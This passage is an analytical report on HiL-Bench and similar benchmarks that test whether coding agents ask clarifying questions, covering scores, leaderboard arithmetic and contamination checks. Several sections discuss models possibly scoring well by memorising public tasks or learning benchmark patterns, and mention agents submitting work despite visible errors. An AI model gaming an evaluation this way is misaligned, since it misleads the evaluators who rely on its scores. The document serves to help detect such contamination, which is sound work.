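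The researchers also conclude that each model family has a stable way of failing that comes from the model, not the task. Their software results weaken this claim, because the models' failures looked more alike there. Self-assessment failures were common in all the models, especially GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini. The researchers read every software run labelled as a self-assessment failure and found none in which a model said the task was infeasible, which was Claude's most distinctive behaviour on SQL.

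A model can also fail differently when a developer switches scaffolds. Trinh and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 asked for help early in SWE-agent and did little to validate its work. In Codex, it explored more at the start and often submitted its work despite visible errors.

### The later spring models

Scale AI added six more models to a later version of the paper. In this table, every task score is pass@3 with the tool:

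| Model | Both domains | SQL | SQL recall | Software | Software recall | Ask-F1, both domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 27% | 52% | 32% | 55% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.7% | 39% | 63% | 15% | 35% | 42% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 33% | 55% | 9% | 27% | 30% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 29% | 43% | 0% | 14% | 40% |
| Grok 4.20 | 8% | 9% | 22% | 7% | 35% | 23% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7% | 14% | 22% | 1% | 2% | 19% |

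GPT-5.5 was the only one of the ten models that solved more software tasks than SQL tasks. It resolved 55% of the software blockers, up from 27% for GPT-5.4, although the paper's text still states that no model exceeded 50%. As recall doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, software pass@3 rose from 1% to 32%. A calculation that treats the blockers as independent gives almost the same rise, from 3% to 33%.

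The precision figures help explain GPT-5.5's gain. If it seldom repeated a question, it asked about 4.5 questions per software task, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4. About 43% of its questions were relevant, down from 52%, which is a modest drop for an agent that asked two and a half times as often. The gain on software therefore came from asking more. On SQL, GPT-5.5 asked about three questions per task instead of 1.7 and also chose them better, with the relevant share rising from 54% to 69%. Rarely asking was evidently not a fixed trait of GPT models.

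Claude Opus 4.7's software score rose from 9% to 15%, while its recall stayed at 35%. It may have used the answers better, or it may have resolved about the same number of blockers but in fewer tasks. The gain is only about nine tasks, so chance could also explain part of it.

### The October scores

On 22 October 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard overview listed these three models at the top, with error margins of four to five points:

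| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | 79.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 65.3% |

The overview doesn't report Ask-F1, recall or separate results for each domain. In June, the leaderboard ranked models by pass@3 across both domains, and these comparisons are based on the assumption that it still did in October.

Muse Wonder's total implies that it solved at least 59% of the software tasks, even if it solved every SQL task, because each domain has 150 tasks. That is nearly twice GPT-5.5's share. The total is also almost the same as the 79.9% that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged across the two domains in April with every answer supplied.

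By the earlier arithmetic, a model that codes perfectly needs about 80% recall to reach a Pass@3 of 79.7%. GPT-5.5's overall recall was 53%. Pass@3 nearly tripled between these two models, but recall may have risen by only about half.

### What could explain the rise

Better coding is part of the explanation. The top three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a later version of the benchmark behind HiL-Bench's software tasks, each scored above 99% in October. But better coding helps only once the agent has the missing information. If GPT-5.5, like GPT-5.4, could have solved 77% of HiL-Bench's tasks with full information, perfect coding would have raised its score from 29% to about 38%. Most of the rise to 80% must therefore come from getting past more blockers.

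The newer models may be better at noticing gaps, in which case they would see that nothing in the database defines a quick pit stop and ask only about that. Or they may have picked up a habit of asking about almost every value in a ticket, including ones they could have looked up. Pass@3 can't distinguish the two, because needless questions don't make a task fail.

Suppose two agents each resolve 80% of the blockers, or about three per task. One asks five questions per task, 60% of them relevant, and has an Ask-F1 of 69%. The other asks twenty, 15% of them relevant, and has an Ask-F1 of 25%. Both could score about 80% on the leaderboard, though few people would want to work with an agent that asks so many irrelevant questions.

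The experiment with stronger instructions in *HiL-Dynamics* shows how much an agent can gain by asking more often. Codex went from 0.5 questions per run to 4.7, and its pass@3 rose from 7% to 53%. The model was GPT-5.5 throughout, so a rise nearly as large as the one on the leaderboard did not require a new model. A developer could produce a similar effect by training a model to ask more readily by default. Under the same instructions, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per run, and it solved only 15% of the tasks even with the best settings that Trinh and colleagues found.

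Training on similar tasks could have made models better at both noticing problems and asking about them. Two-thirds of HiL-Bench's tasks are public, and so is the method for making more. Scale AI's researchers had shown in April that a small model could learn to ask better questions by training on 120 such tasks. If training teaches a model to look for conflicting requirements and undefined terms, the model should also do better on real tickets.

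But a model could also learn the benchmark's patterns. Every task has three to five blockers, their resolutions are never in the repository, and the judge favors narrow questions. An agent that learned this could keep asking narrow questions until it got about four answers. It would do well on HiL-Bench but would then look for four gaps even in a ticket that had none. Developers could also have trained models on the public answers, and comparing scores on the public and private tasks would help detect this.

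These explanations predict different results in tests that evaluators could run on the October models:

| Test | Better noticing | Habit of asking | Learned benchmark patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the questions on ordinary HiL-Bench tasks | Few, mostly relevant | Many, often needless | About as many as there are blockers |
| Supply every resolution but leave the tool available | Almost no questions | Nearly as many questions as before | Continued searching for three to five gaps |
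| Use tasks with one gap, or with answers in the repository | Questions only about real gaps | Many needless questions | Too many questions, including about details in the code |
| Remove the mention of a person from the prompt but keep the tool | A small drop in recall | A small drop if the habit comes from training, a large one if it depends on the prompt | A large drop if the model relies on the familiar prompt |

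The last test is the weakest, because a model that notices gaps well may still need the prompt to invite questions. Supplying every resolution shows more clearly whether a model asks because it notices gaps or out of habit.

Evaluators should also run the October models without the tool, since the original necessity check covered only earlier models. If Muse Wonder solved 20% of the tasks without it, some of the rise would come from better guesses or from answers it had seen before. If it still solved almost none, its score with the tool would have to come mainly from asking.

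## Comparing scores on public and held-out tasks

HiL-Bench scores rose after Scale AI published 200 of the 300 tasks, so some of the newer models may have been trained on those tasks. The company keeps the other 100 tasks, 50 per domain, private as a held-out set so that developers can't train or tune models on them. A model that memorised answers to the public tasks should do worse on the private ones, but checking this requires a separate score for each set. Scale AI's researchers give separate scores for software and SQL, but neither their paper nor the leaderboard gives separate scores for public and private tasks.

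Evaluators began to keep tasks private because public benchmarks end up on the web, and developers train models on text from the web. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University checked 31 open-source models and concluded that leaked test data had probably distorted the results of several. The article also mentions GSM1k, a set of maths problems that Scale AI built partly to show that some well-known models were overfitted to the public benchmark GSM8k, meaning that they did better on its problems than on new problems of the same kind.

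### What a public blocker task gives away

A leaked solution to an ordinary coding task helps an agent write the patch, but a leaked blocker resolution also gives it the missing information it was meant to ask for. For example, a model that saw the pit-stop task and the registered limit for a "quick" stop in training can write the correct query without asking, which raises its pass@3 and lowers its blocker recall.

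Scale AI links to the data and to the code for running the benchmark. Outside evaluators need the blocker registry to run ask_human() themselves, and the hidden tests or the reference query to score the result. The public release therefore presumably contains all of these, unless Scale AI runs the judge or the scoring on its own servers. A model could learn something different from each part:

| What leaks | What a model could learn | Would it do worse on private tasks? |
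|---|---|---|
| The altered task | Where this task's gaps are | Yes |
| The resolutions | The answers, without asking | Yes |
| The trigger questions | How to word a question so that the judge accepts it | Only partly, since the same judge handles both sets |
| The style of the gaps | To look for three to five undefined terms or conflicting requirements | No |

As the last row shows, annotators built the private tasks by the same rules as the public ones, so a model that has learned to expect this kind of gap will do well on both. Comparing the two scores won't reveal this. To detect it, evaluators would need tasks built differently, including some with no gaps.

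Some private tasks may also be based on public ones. Annotators made each software task by altering one from SWE-Bench Pro, and 731 of those originals are public. If an annotator hid a requirement and registered its original wording as the resolution, a model that has memorized the original task already has the answer. The necessity check should have removed such tasks if the reference models had memorized the originals, but it can't rule out memorization by models trained later. Comparing scores on the two sets would not reveal this leak if it raised both equally, which it could.

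### One score for both sets

The published scores suggest that the leaderboard combines public and private tasks. In June, Scale AI listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 27.67%, which is 83 tasks out of 300 and can't be a whole number of tasks out of 100 or 200. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.3% of the SQL tasks, or 59 out of 150, whereas a score on only the 100 public SQL tasks would be a whole percentage. Adding its 14 solved software tasks gives 73 out of 300, or 24.33%, which matches its leaderboard score.

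The error margins provide a second check. They match the upper half of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing the uncertainty in a proportion. If p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96, the upper limit is:

upper limit = [ p + z²/2n + z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 83 out of 300, the upper limit is 32.99%. That is 5.32 points above the score, and the leaderboard gives ±5.32. The same calculation works for other models, with one exception of a hundredth of a point:

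| Model | Published score | Tasks solved that fit it | Calculated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.67 ± 5.32 | 83 of 300 | 5.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.33 ± 3.83 | 28 of 300 | 3.83 |
| Grok 4.20 | 8.00 ± 4.60 | 16 of 200 | 4.60 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 ± 4.17 | 239 of 300 | 4.17 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.89 ± 5.12 | 198 of 296 | 5.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 ± 5.19 | 194 of 297 | 5.19 |

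The results for seven of the eight models on the June leaderboard fit a total of 300 tasks. The exception is Grok 4.20, whose score of 8% is possible with 300 tasks, but with a margin of 3.63. Its published margin fits 200 tasks, the size of the public set, so Scale AI probably tested it on the public tasks alone.

All of this is inferred from the arithmetic, since Scale AI does not explain the margins on the HiL-Bench page. Deng and colleagues do state that the margin on the related SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard is a 95% confidence interval based on binomial methods, which include the Wilson interval.

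A Wilson interval is usually lopsided, so using its upper margin as the ± value for both sides is slightly misleading. Muse Wonder's interval runs from 74.8% to 83.8%, but "79.67 ± 4.17" implies a lower end of 75.5%.

The totals of 296 and 297 may mean that a few tasks failed to run. *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes this as fairly common. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of that benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, and OpenAI used only 477 for GPT-5. The missing tasks hardly affect the HiL-Bench scores. If GPT-6 Astra had failed all three of its missing tasks, its score would be 64.7% instead of 65.3%.

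Combining the sets matters more, because very different results can produce the same total. Muse Wonder's 239 solved tasks could be 159 public and 80 private, or about 80% of each set. They could also be 170 public and 69 private, or 85% and 69%. If it had solved every public task, the other 39 would be private, giving the lowest private score possible with this total, 39%.

### How large a gap would have to be

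Suppose Scale AI published both scores, and a model had solved 68% of the public tasks and 60% of the private ones. The eight-point gap could easily be chance. If a model is equally good at both sets and solves a share p of the tasks, the difference between its two scores will stay within this margin 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of public and private tasks. If the pass rate is 65% and there are 200 public tasks and 100 private ones, the margin is about 11 points.

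A real gap of 11 points would still go undetected about half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below the margin as often as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, evaluators would need the real one to be about 16 points:

| Comparison | Margin | Real gap needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Both domains, pass rate near 65% | 11 points | 16 points |
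| One domain (100 public, 50 private), pass rate near 65% | 16 points | 23 points |
| Both domains without ask_human(), pass rate near 5% | 5 points | 7 points |

The comparison without ask_human() is the most sensitive test for memorised answers. Agents should solve almost nothing in that condition, so there is little random variation to hide a difference. If a model solved 15% of the public tasks without asking and 3% of the private ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the model would probably have memorised some of the public resolutions. The test can't detect a model that has memorised where the gaps are but still asks about them.

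With the tool available, a fairly small loss of recall can produce an 11-point gap in pass@3. If tasks have four blockers and an agent's recall falls from 80% on public tasks to 75% on private ones, its calculated pass@3 falls from 79% to 68%. Evaluators would need about 1,400 tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap at a pass rate near 65%.

### Allowing for unequal difficulty

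A model can also score lower on the private tasks because they are harder. If Scale AI assigned tasks to the two sets at random, the margin allows for differences in difficulty that arise by chance. But its researchers don't explain how they assigned the tasks. If they published the tasks with the clearest blockers and kept the rest private, for example, even a model that had never seen the public tasks would score higher on them.

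A matched design would reduce this problem. Before release, the designers would pair tasks that share a programming language or database and have similar blockers and full-information scores, then randomly choose one task in each pair to publish. They can no longer do this for the existing tasks, but they could still compare the public and held-out sets on those features and report any imbalance.

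Older models can serve as controls. GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were all tested in the experiments that accompanied the benchmark's release, so they can't have been trained on the published tasks. If they solved an average of 26% of the public tasks and 20% of the private ones, the six-point gap would suggest that the private tasks are harder. If a newer model solved 70% and 56%, its gap would be 14 points, eight more than the older models' gap.

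This subtraction adds random error from the older models' scores. If the two models' successes on a task were independent, correcting a 65% model with a single 24% model would widen the margin of error from 11 points to about 15. The correction works better when the same tasks are hard for both models, or when evaluators average several older models. The April models are also weak controls for software, where GPT-5.4 solved only two tasks. Their full-information runs would be more useful for comparing how hard the coding is, though they can't show whether missing information is harder to notice in one set.

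Evaluators could avoid much of this by making a private twin of each public task, with the same code and the same gap but a different resolution. In the pit-stop task, they might change the limit for a quick stop by half a second. A model that had memorised the public answer would write the old limit into its query, which would be far more direct evidence of memorisation than a difference between two averages. Twins also reduce random error, because each task is compared with a near-copy. With 200 pairs, and different outcomes in a fifth of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points.

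### SWE-Bench Pro's three sets

SWE-Bench Pro, the source of HiL-Bench's software tasks, has two kinds of private set. Deng and colleagues divided its 1,865 tasks as follows:

| Set | Tasks | Source | What the researchers publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Tasks and results |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories from startups | Results only |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Neither |

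The open-source repositories have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect these licences to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. But the code is still online, so the protection depends on developers choosing to leave it out of their training data. The startups' code is better protected because it was never public.

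In early results from Deng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. By the formula above, the margin of error for each difference is a little under six points, so Claude's 4.9-point drop could be due to chance, but GPT-5's 8.2-point drop probably isn't. The real margins are somewhat wider, because tasks from the same repository tend to be similar and the commercial set covers only 18 repositories.

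On their leaderboard page, the researchers take these drops as evidence that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. That may be true, but the drops don't show that the models had memorised the public tasks. The startups' tasks could be harder. A model may also know an open-source project well from its documentation and forum posts without having seen the particular fix, and it wouldn't have that background knowledge of a startup's code.

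The gap in the paper is much larger, with Claude Sonnet 4 solving 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the commercial ones. The two runs probably used different settings. Deng and colleagues give a limit of 50 turns in the paper, but their separate results page lists the same 42.7% under a limit of 250 turns with no cap on cost. If the commercial run had the lower limit, part of the 34-point gap comes from giving the model fewer turns.

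Run settings can affect a score more than the choice of task set. Published scores for GPT-5 on the public tasks include 23.3%, 36.3% and 41.8%, a range of over 18 points, compared with the 8.2-point drop between sets. On the main public leaderboard in October 2026, the top five models, led by Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5%, all ran in a scaffold called mini-swe-agent, while most older entries did not. The best score that OpenAI cites for the public tasks, 80.3%, is well above anything on that leaderboard, so it presumably comes from a different set-up. A public score and a private one are comparable only if the scaffold, turn limit and reasoning settings are the same.

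The held-out set would be a better comparison than the commercial one. Deng and colleagues chose its tasks to resemble the public ones but took them from different repositories, and they keep the set to check for overfitting. With 731 public tasks and 858 held-out ones, the margin of error on the difference between two scores near 65% would be about five points, less than half of HiL-Bench's. But they don't publish held-out results on their leaderboards, so outsiders can compare public scores only with those from the commercial set, which differs from the public one in both secrecy and type of code.

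### The V2 sets

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because models had seen its tasks, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a stopgap. It withdrew that recommendation after auditing the public tasks. By October 2026, Scale AI was listing two newer sets, V2 Full and V2 HARD, with these top scores:

| Model and scaffold | V2 Full | V2 HARD |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 99.40 ± 0.40 | 98.00 |
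| Gemini 4 Argon in mini-swe-agent | 99.22 ± 0.45 | 92.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 99.10 ± 0.50 | 92.20 |

These scores suggest that Scale AI repaired or removed most of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks in V2 Full had tests that rejected correct solutions, a model could reach 99% only if it had information about what nearly all of those tests required.

The best models' scores on V2 Full differ by less than the margins of error, so the set can no longer be used to rank them. On V2 HARD, Claude Opus 5's score still differs from the other two by about six points, though Scale AI gives no margins of error for that set. The company says the tasks in both sets come from public open-source repositories, so a high score could reflect ability, familiarity with the code, or both.

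A private counterpart to V2 would help here, and its results would be easier to interpret because public scores are so high. When a model solves 99% of public tasks, its score varies little by chance. If it solved only 90% of 300 comparable private tasks, with a margin of error of about three points, the drop would be clear. On HiL-Bench, where scores are closer to the middle of the range, a nine-point drop would be within the margin of error.

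### Listing a model at first encounter

Scale AI allows a model on its leaderboards only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts. This rule matters even for private tasks, because testing a commercial model usually means sending its developer's servers the ticket, the code the agent reads, and each reply from ask_human(). The developer could keep this material and use it to train its next model.

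Full-information runs expose the most about a task, because the prompt contains every resolution. Scale AI's researchers ran this condition on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two of the SQL scores, 88.7% and 90.7%, correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 150 but not out of 100, so the runs almost certainly included the private tasks. The developers' servers have probably received all the private SQL tasks with their resolutions. There is no evidence that any developer stored or trained on them, and contracts may forbid it, but the tasks are no longer strictly unseen. Scale AI could avoid this exposure for open-weight models by running them on its own machines.

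Scale AI seems to apply the rule loosely. Under a strict reading, each developer could list only the models from its first evaluation, but HiL-Bench has listed Claude Opus 4.6 and later Claude Opus 4.7, as well as several generations of OpenAI models. Perhaps Scale AI doesn't count its own earlier evaluations as encounters with the prompts, and wants to exclude only developers that obtained them in some other way.

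On either reading, the rule is hard to apply to the public tasks. Since April, any developer has been able to download them without telling Scale AI, and a web crawler could have collected them without the developer noticing. A company that first tests a model on HiL-Bench in October may therefore have already encountered the prompts, even if it has had no earlier contact with Scale AI. Scale AI could ask developers whether they excluded the public tasks from training, but it would have to rely on their answers.

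The held-out tasks have also had other uses. Scale AI's researchers used 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks per domain when they trained a small model to ask better questions. If all of these came from HiL-Bench, they made up the entire domain, and at least 20 of the training tasks were private. *HiL-Dynamics* reports scores for different instructions, such as 7.3% and 53.3%, that are possible with 150 or 300 tasks but not with 100 or 200. Trinh and colleagues therefore probably chose between instructions partly by their scores on private tasks, which would make those tasks a poor independent test of the winning instructions. Neither experiment gives other developers an advantage unless the trained model, its records or the answers leave the company.

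Scale AI could publish separate public and private scores for the models it has already tested on all 300 tasks, without rerunning any tests. For future models, it could write a new private set for each round of testing, so that no developer would have seen the prompts. With 100 tasks, each score would have a margin of error of eight or nine points. That is too wide to rank Muse Spark 1.3 against GPT-6 Astra, but narrow enough to show whether Muse Wonder's score would fall from 80% to 60% on unseen tasks.

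## Experiments with simulated users, clients and colleagues

HiL-Bench's fixed replies make its tests repeatable, but real colleagues don't answer from a script. Simulated users word their own replies, so researchers can also test whether an agent understands the answers and whether it follows up when a colleague stalls.

### Shortened issues

Vijayvargiya and colleagues built Ambig-SWE in 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They had GPT-4o turn the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified into summaries that describe the general problem but omit the details needed to fix it. On average, a summary keeps about 18% of the original's words.

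Agents worked in three settings: with the original issue, with the summary alone, and with the summary plus a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user. It had the original issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files to change, and it replied "I don't have that information" when these didn't contain the answer.

In the third setting, the prompt required agents to ask but limited them to three exchanges. The results therefore show how well agents question a user and apply the answers, not whether they would have chosen to ask. Every model solved more tasks with the user than without, with relative gains of up to 74%.

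With the original issues, which fully described the bugs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved about 50% of the tasks and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, solved about 69%. When the models had to get the details from the user, Claude Sonnet 4 did only slightly better, solving 41.8% to Claude Sonnet 3.5's 39.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 thus kept 61% of its original score, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept about 80%.

The researchers measured how much an agent learned by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They made one embedding from the summary alone and another from the summary plus the user's answers. A greater distance between the two counted as more learning. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount (0.136 and 0.135), yet Haiku solved only 26.8% of the tasks. Either Haiku made poorer use of similar information,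 or it learned less useful things. The measure doesn't show which, because an irrelevant answer can change an embedding as much as a decisive one.

In some runs, agents asked which files to change. Deepseek-v2 solved 13% of the tasks where it obtained file locations and 5% of the others. Qwen 3 Coder solved 40% of the tasks where it obtained them and 48% of the others, and it often searched the code for the locations even after receiving them. Because the agents chose when to ask, the tasks in each group may also have differed in difficulty.

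In the experiment with three prompt wordings, agents received either the original issue or a summary of it. With its best prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose whether to ask 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 84%, while no other model exceeded 69%.

Two features of this experiment limit how well its results apply to ordinary tickets. The summaries are short and contain fewer code snippets and error messages than naturally vague issues, so they are easy to spot, and an agent could do well by asking about anything brief. The researchers also counted only questions from the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for ten turns before asking would be recorded as having missed the gap. The scores are now mainly useful as a record of how reluctant coding agents were at the time to ask questions.

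### Counting needless questions

Ambig-SWE removes most of an issue at once. In *LHAW*, published in February 2026, Scale AI's researchers removed one or two pieces of information at a time, then tested whether the loss mattered.

A language model first splits a task description into pieces and gives each two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability is how easily an agent could recover the value. The pieces are ranked by:

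priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In one task, the agent formats a spreadsheet and must colour the header cells sky blue (#87CEEB). The colour code has a priority of 1 if a wrong colour fails the task and nothing else in the task hints at the code. A file name that the agent could find by listing a folder would have a priority of 0.5.

The model can delete the piece or replace it with a vague phrase ("a specific shade of blue") or a generic one ("an appropriate color"). The final benchmark uses deletion, but the researchers tried all three on 233 candidate variants of office tasks. Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of them after deletions, 28% with generic phrases and 19% with vague ones. The researchers suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to assume it knows which file is meant, and that a deletion is easier to notice.

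Agents then attempt each variant several times, and the outcomes determine its class:

| Class | What happens when agents run it | Variants from SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails | 31 |
| Divergent | Some runs succeed, and the results differ | 34 |
| Benign | Every run succeeds in the same way | 35 |

The researchers discard variants where the deletion creates a different but complete task. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", which gives an agent no reason to ask a question. The final set of 285 variants consists of the 100 in the table, 85 from TheAgentCompany, a simulated office, and 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents use a range of software tools.

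Benign variants are missing information that agents can recover without help, so a question about one interrupts the user for little benefit. HiL-Bench has no such tasks. On the 100 variants from SWE-Bench Pro, the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs with a question | Pass@3 without a user | Pass@3 with a user | Outcome-critical variants: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% | 0% / 71% |
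| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% | 26% / 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% | 45% / 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% | 39% / 35% |

The paper doesn't break down the questions on these variants by class, but the totals give some bounds. GPT-5.2 asked in 243 of 300 runs. Only 195 runs were on outcome-critical or divergent variants, so it must have asked in at least 48 of the 105 benign runs, or 46%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in about 33 runs in total, so it asked in at most 35% of the runs on outcome-critical variants.

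Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, so its two scores should differ only by chance. Its pass rate still changed by four to nine points in each class, so differences of that size between other models' scores could also be due to chance.

GPT-5.2's large gain also calls for some caution. Without a user, it solved none of the outcome-critical variants and all of the others, as would happen if the researchers had sorted the variants by GPT-5.2's own runs. Some variants would then count as outcome-critical because GPT-5.2 had been unlucky. A model with a 20% chance of success per run fails three times in a row about half the time, and has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in the next three runs without asking anything. Luck probably explains only part of the gain, because GPT-5.2 solved all 69 of the other variants again when it had a user.

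The same uncertainty affects the benign class. If a model guesses correctly 80% of the time on a variant, it succeeds in all three runs about half the time, so the variant could easily be classed as benign. A question about it would then count as needless, although it would prevent a failure in one run out of five.

The researchers did count questions by class on the variants from TheAgentCompany, using GPT-5.2 with four prompting methods. With the simplest method, the agent asked questions in 74% of runs on outcome-critical variants and 58% of runs on benign ones. When the prompt made it write a plan first, it asked in 77% of outcome-critical runs and 88% of benign runs, so it asked more often where it needed less help. There were only 15 benign variants, but the result suggests that planning made the agent list open questions without helping it judge which ones mattered.

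The researchers also varied how the prompt described the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the MCP-Atlas variants with a user who was waiting to answer questions, one who was working on something else, or a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual error. The gain is the rise in the share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain over having no user |
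|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Available but busy | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Not to be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked the executive fewer than half as many questions as it asked the waiting user but kept about two-thirds of the benefit, so it had some sense of which questions mattered most. The 124 questions to the executive gained an average of 0.13 points each, while the 142 extra questions to the waiting user gained 0.06 each. For a developer deciding whether to encourage more questions, the 0.06 figure is the better guide, because the average over all questions overstates the value of the extra ones.

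*LHAW* is less useful for studying contradictory requirements or ambiguous phrases, because it creates gaps only by removing information from the task description. Its simulated user also answers only questions about the removed information and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. Like HiL-Bench's rejections, that reply reveals to the agent that it can safely guess.

### A client who answers before the work begins

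*SWE-Clar* (October 2026), by researchers from the freelance marketplace Upwork and two universities, tests separately whether an agent gets an answer and whether it understands that answer. The researchers based 100 tasks on real jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra identified each job's requirements from the original request and the messages between client and freelancer. Two human reviewers checked that the requirements, questions and tests in each task agreed.

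The agent starts with an incomplete request and a workspace. It can read the files and question a simulated client for as long as it chooses, but it can't write code until it ends the conversation. The researchers then copy everything the agent has learned into two runs. In one, it builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers roughly five questions on what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. These questions could alert the agent to something it had overlooked, so they are never shown in the run that builds the software.

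A second model, the supervisor, checks every reply from the client before the agent receives it. The supervisor sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. Of these, 46% changed from wrong to right, 3% changed from right to wrong, and 7.5% stayed wrong. At least 300 of the client's first drafts, or about 7% of all replies, were therefore wrong, even though the client had the full requirements. Ambig-SWE and LHAW have no supervisor, so wrong answers from their simulated users may have caused some of the failures attributed to agents.

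GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks and scored 87.5% on the questions, the highest of nine models on both. GLM-5.3 Flash passed the fewest tasks, 39%, and scored 73.2% on the questions. The two scores were strongly correlated across the nine models (0.89), but this doesn't show that better questioning caused the better software, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both.

GPT-6 Astra failed the tests for about 11% of the 512 requirements, but it had explained about two-thirds of those correctly in the other run, so its main difficulty was turning requirements into code. GLM-5.3 Flash failed about 23% and had explained only a third of those correctly, so misunderstanding or missing information played a larger part. The shares explained correctly may overstate what the agents understood while coding, since a question about a case such as empty search results can make an agent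 consider it for the first time.

The researchers also gave two of the cheaper models three levels of access to the requirements:

| Model | Measure | No client | Client answers questions | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Score on the questions | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
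| GLM-5.3 Flash | Score on the questions | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 tasks when it had to question the client and 25 when it was given every requirement. About half of its failures with the client therefore came from information it hadn't obtained or had misunderstood, and the other half would probably have happened anyway. GLM-5.3 Flash had a similar split, failing 61 tasks with the client and 29 when given every requirement.

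Agents missed this information even though they could ask as many questions as they wanted without penalty. When they chose to end the conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. These averages exclude unusually short and long conversations. Agents could sometimes work out the rest from partial answers or the workspace, so they passed more tasks than the disclosure figures would suggest. Of the requirements the client had fully disclosed, agents explained 3% to 6% incorrectly and another 2% to 15% only in part.

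GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and the supervisor, grades the answers, and is also one of the nine models tested. It might find its own way of asking and answering easier to follow. The results show no obvious sign of this, since it had the lowest score on the questions, but a different client could still change the ranking.

### Asking first or asking along the way

An appendix to *SWE-Clar* compares the usual procedure with one in which agents can switch between questioning the client and writing code. The second gives an agent every option it has in the first, plus the chance to ask about problems it discovers while building. It still produced much worse software:

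| Model | Tasks passed, questions first | Tasks passed, questions throughout | Passed only with questions first | Passed only with questions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 26% | 30 tasks | 7 tasks |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 13% | 29 tasks | 3 tasks |

The researchers suggest that answers received during coding forced the agents to keep revising their assumptions, until they confused old assumptions with current requirements. Another possibility is that the agents asked fewer questions, because a separate phase that an agent must deliberately end works as a reminder to ask, while an agent that can start coding at once may proceed with the information it already has.

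GPT-5.6 Luna scored 59.0% on the questions when it could ask the client throughout, compared with 41.4% with no client and 71.8% when it asked first. It may have learned less or remembered less, and the scores fit either explanation. The number of questions agents asked under each procedure and the number of requirements the client disclosed would show which is right, but the appendix doesn't report them.

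The result agrees with the experiment by Gulati and colleagues, in which early answers helped more than late ones. It is also consistent with HiL-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 found few gaps until it could explore the database. Agents in *SWE-Clar* can likewise inspect the workspace before they ask. In both cases, agents do better when they explore before asking and get answers before they build much.

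That doesn't justify cutting off questions once coding starts. In the Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements that came up after the initial request appeared in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages, and the other 31% came later. Clients in the benchmark never change their minds, because the researchers used the final version of any requirement that had changed. The comparison also covers only two small models, and stronger ones may be better at working new answers into existing code.

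A developer could combine the two procedures by requiring an agent to investigate and ask questions before it edits anything, then leaving the question tool available while it edits. The experiment did not test this combination.

### Twenty-six colleagues

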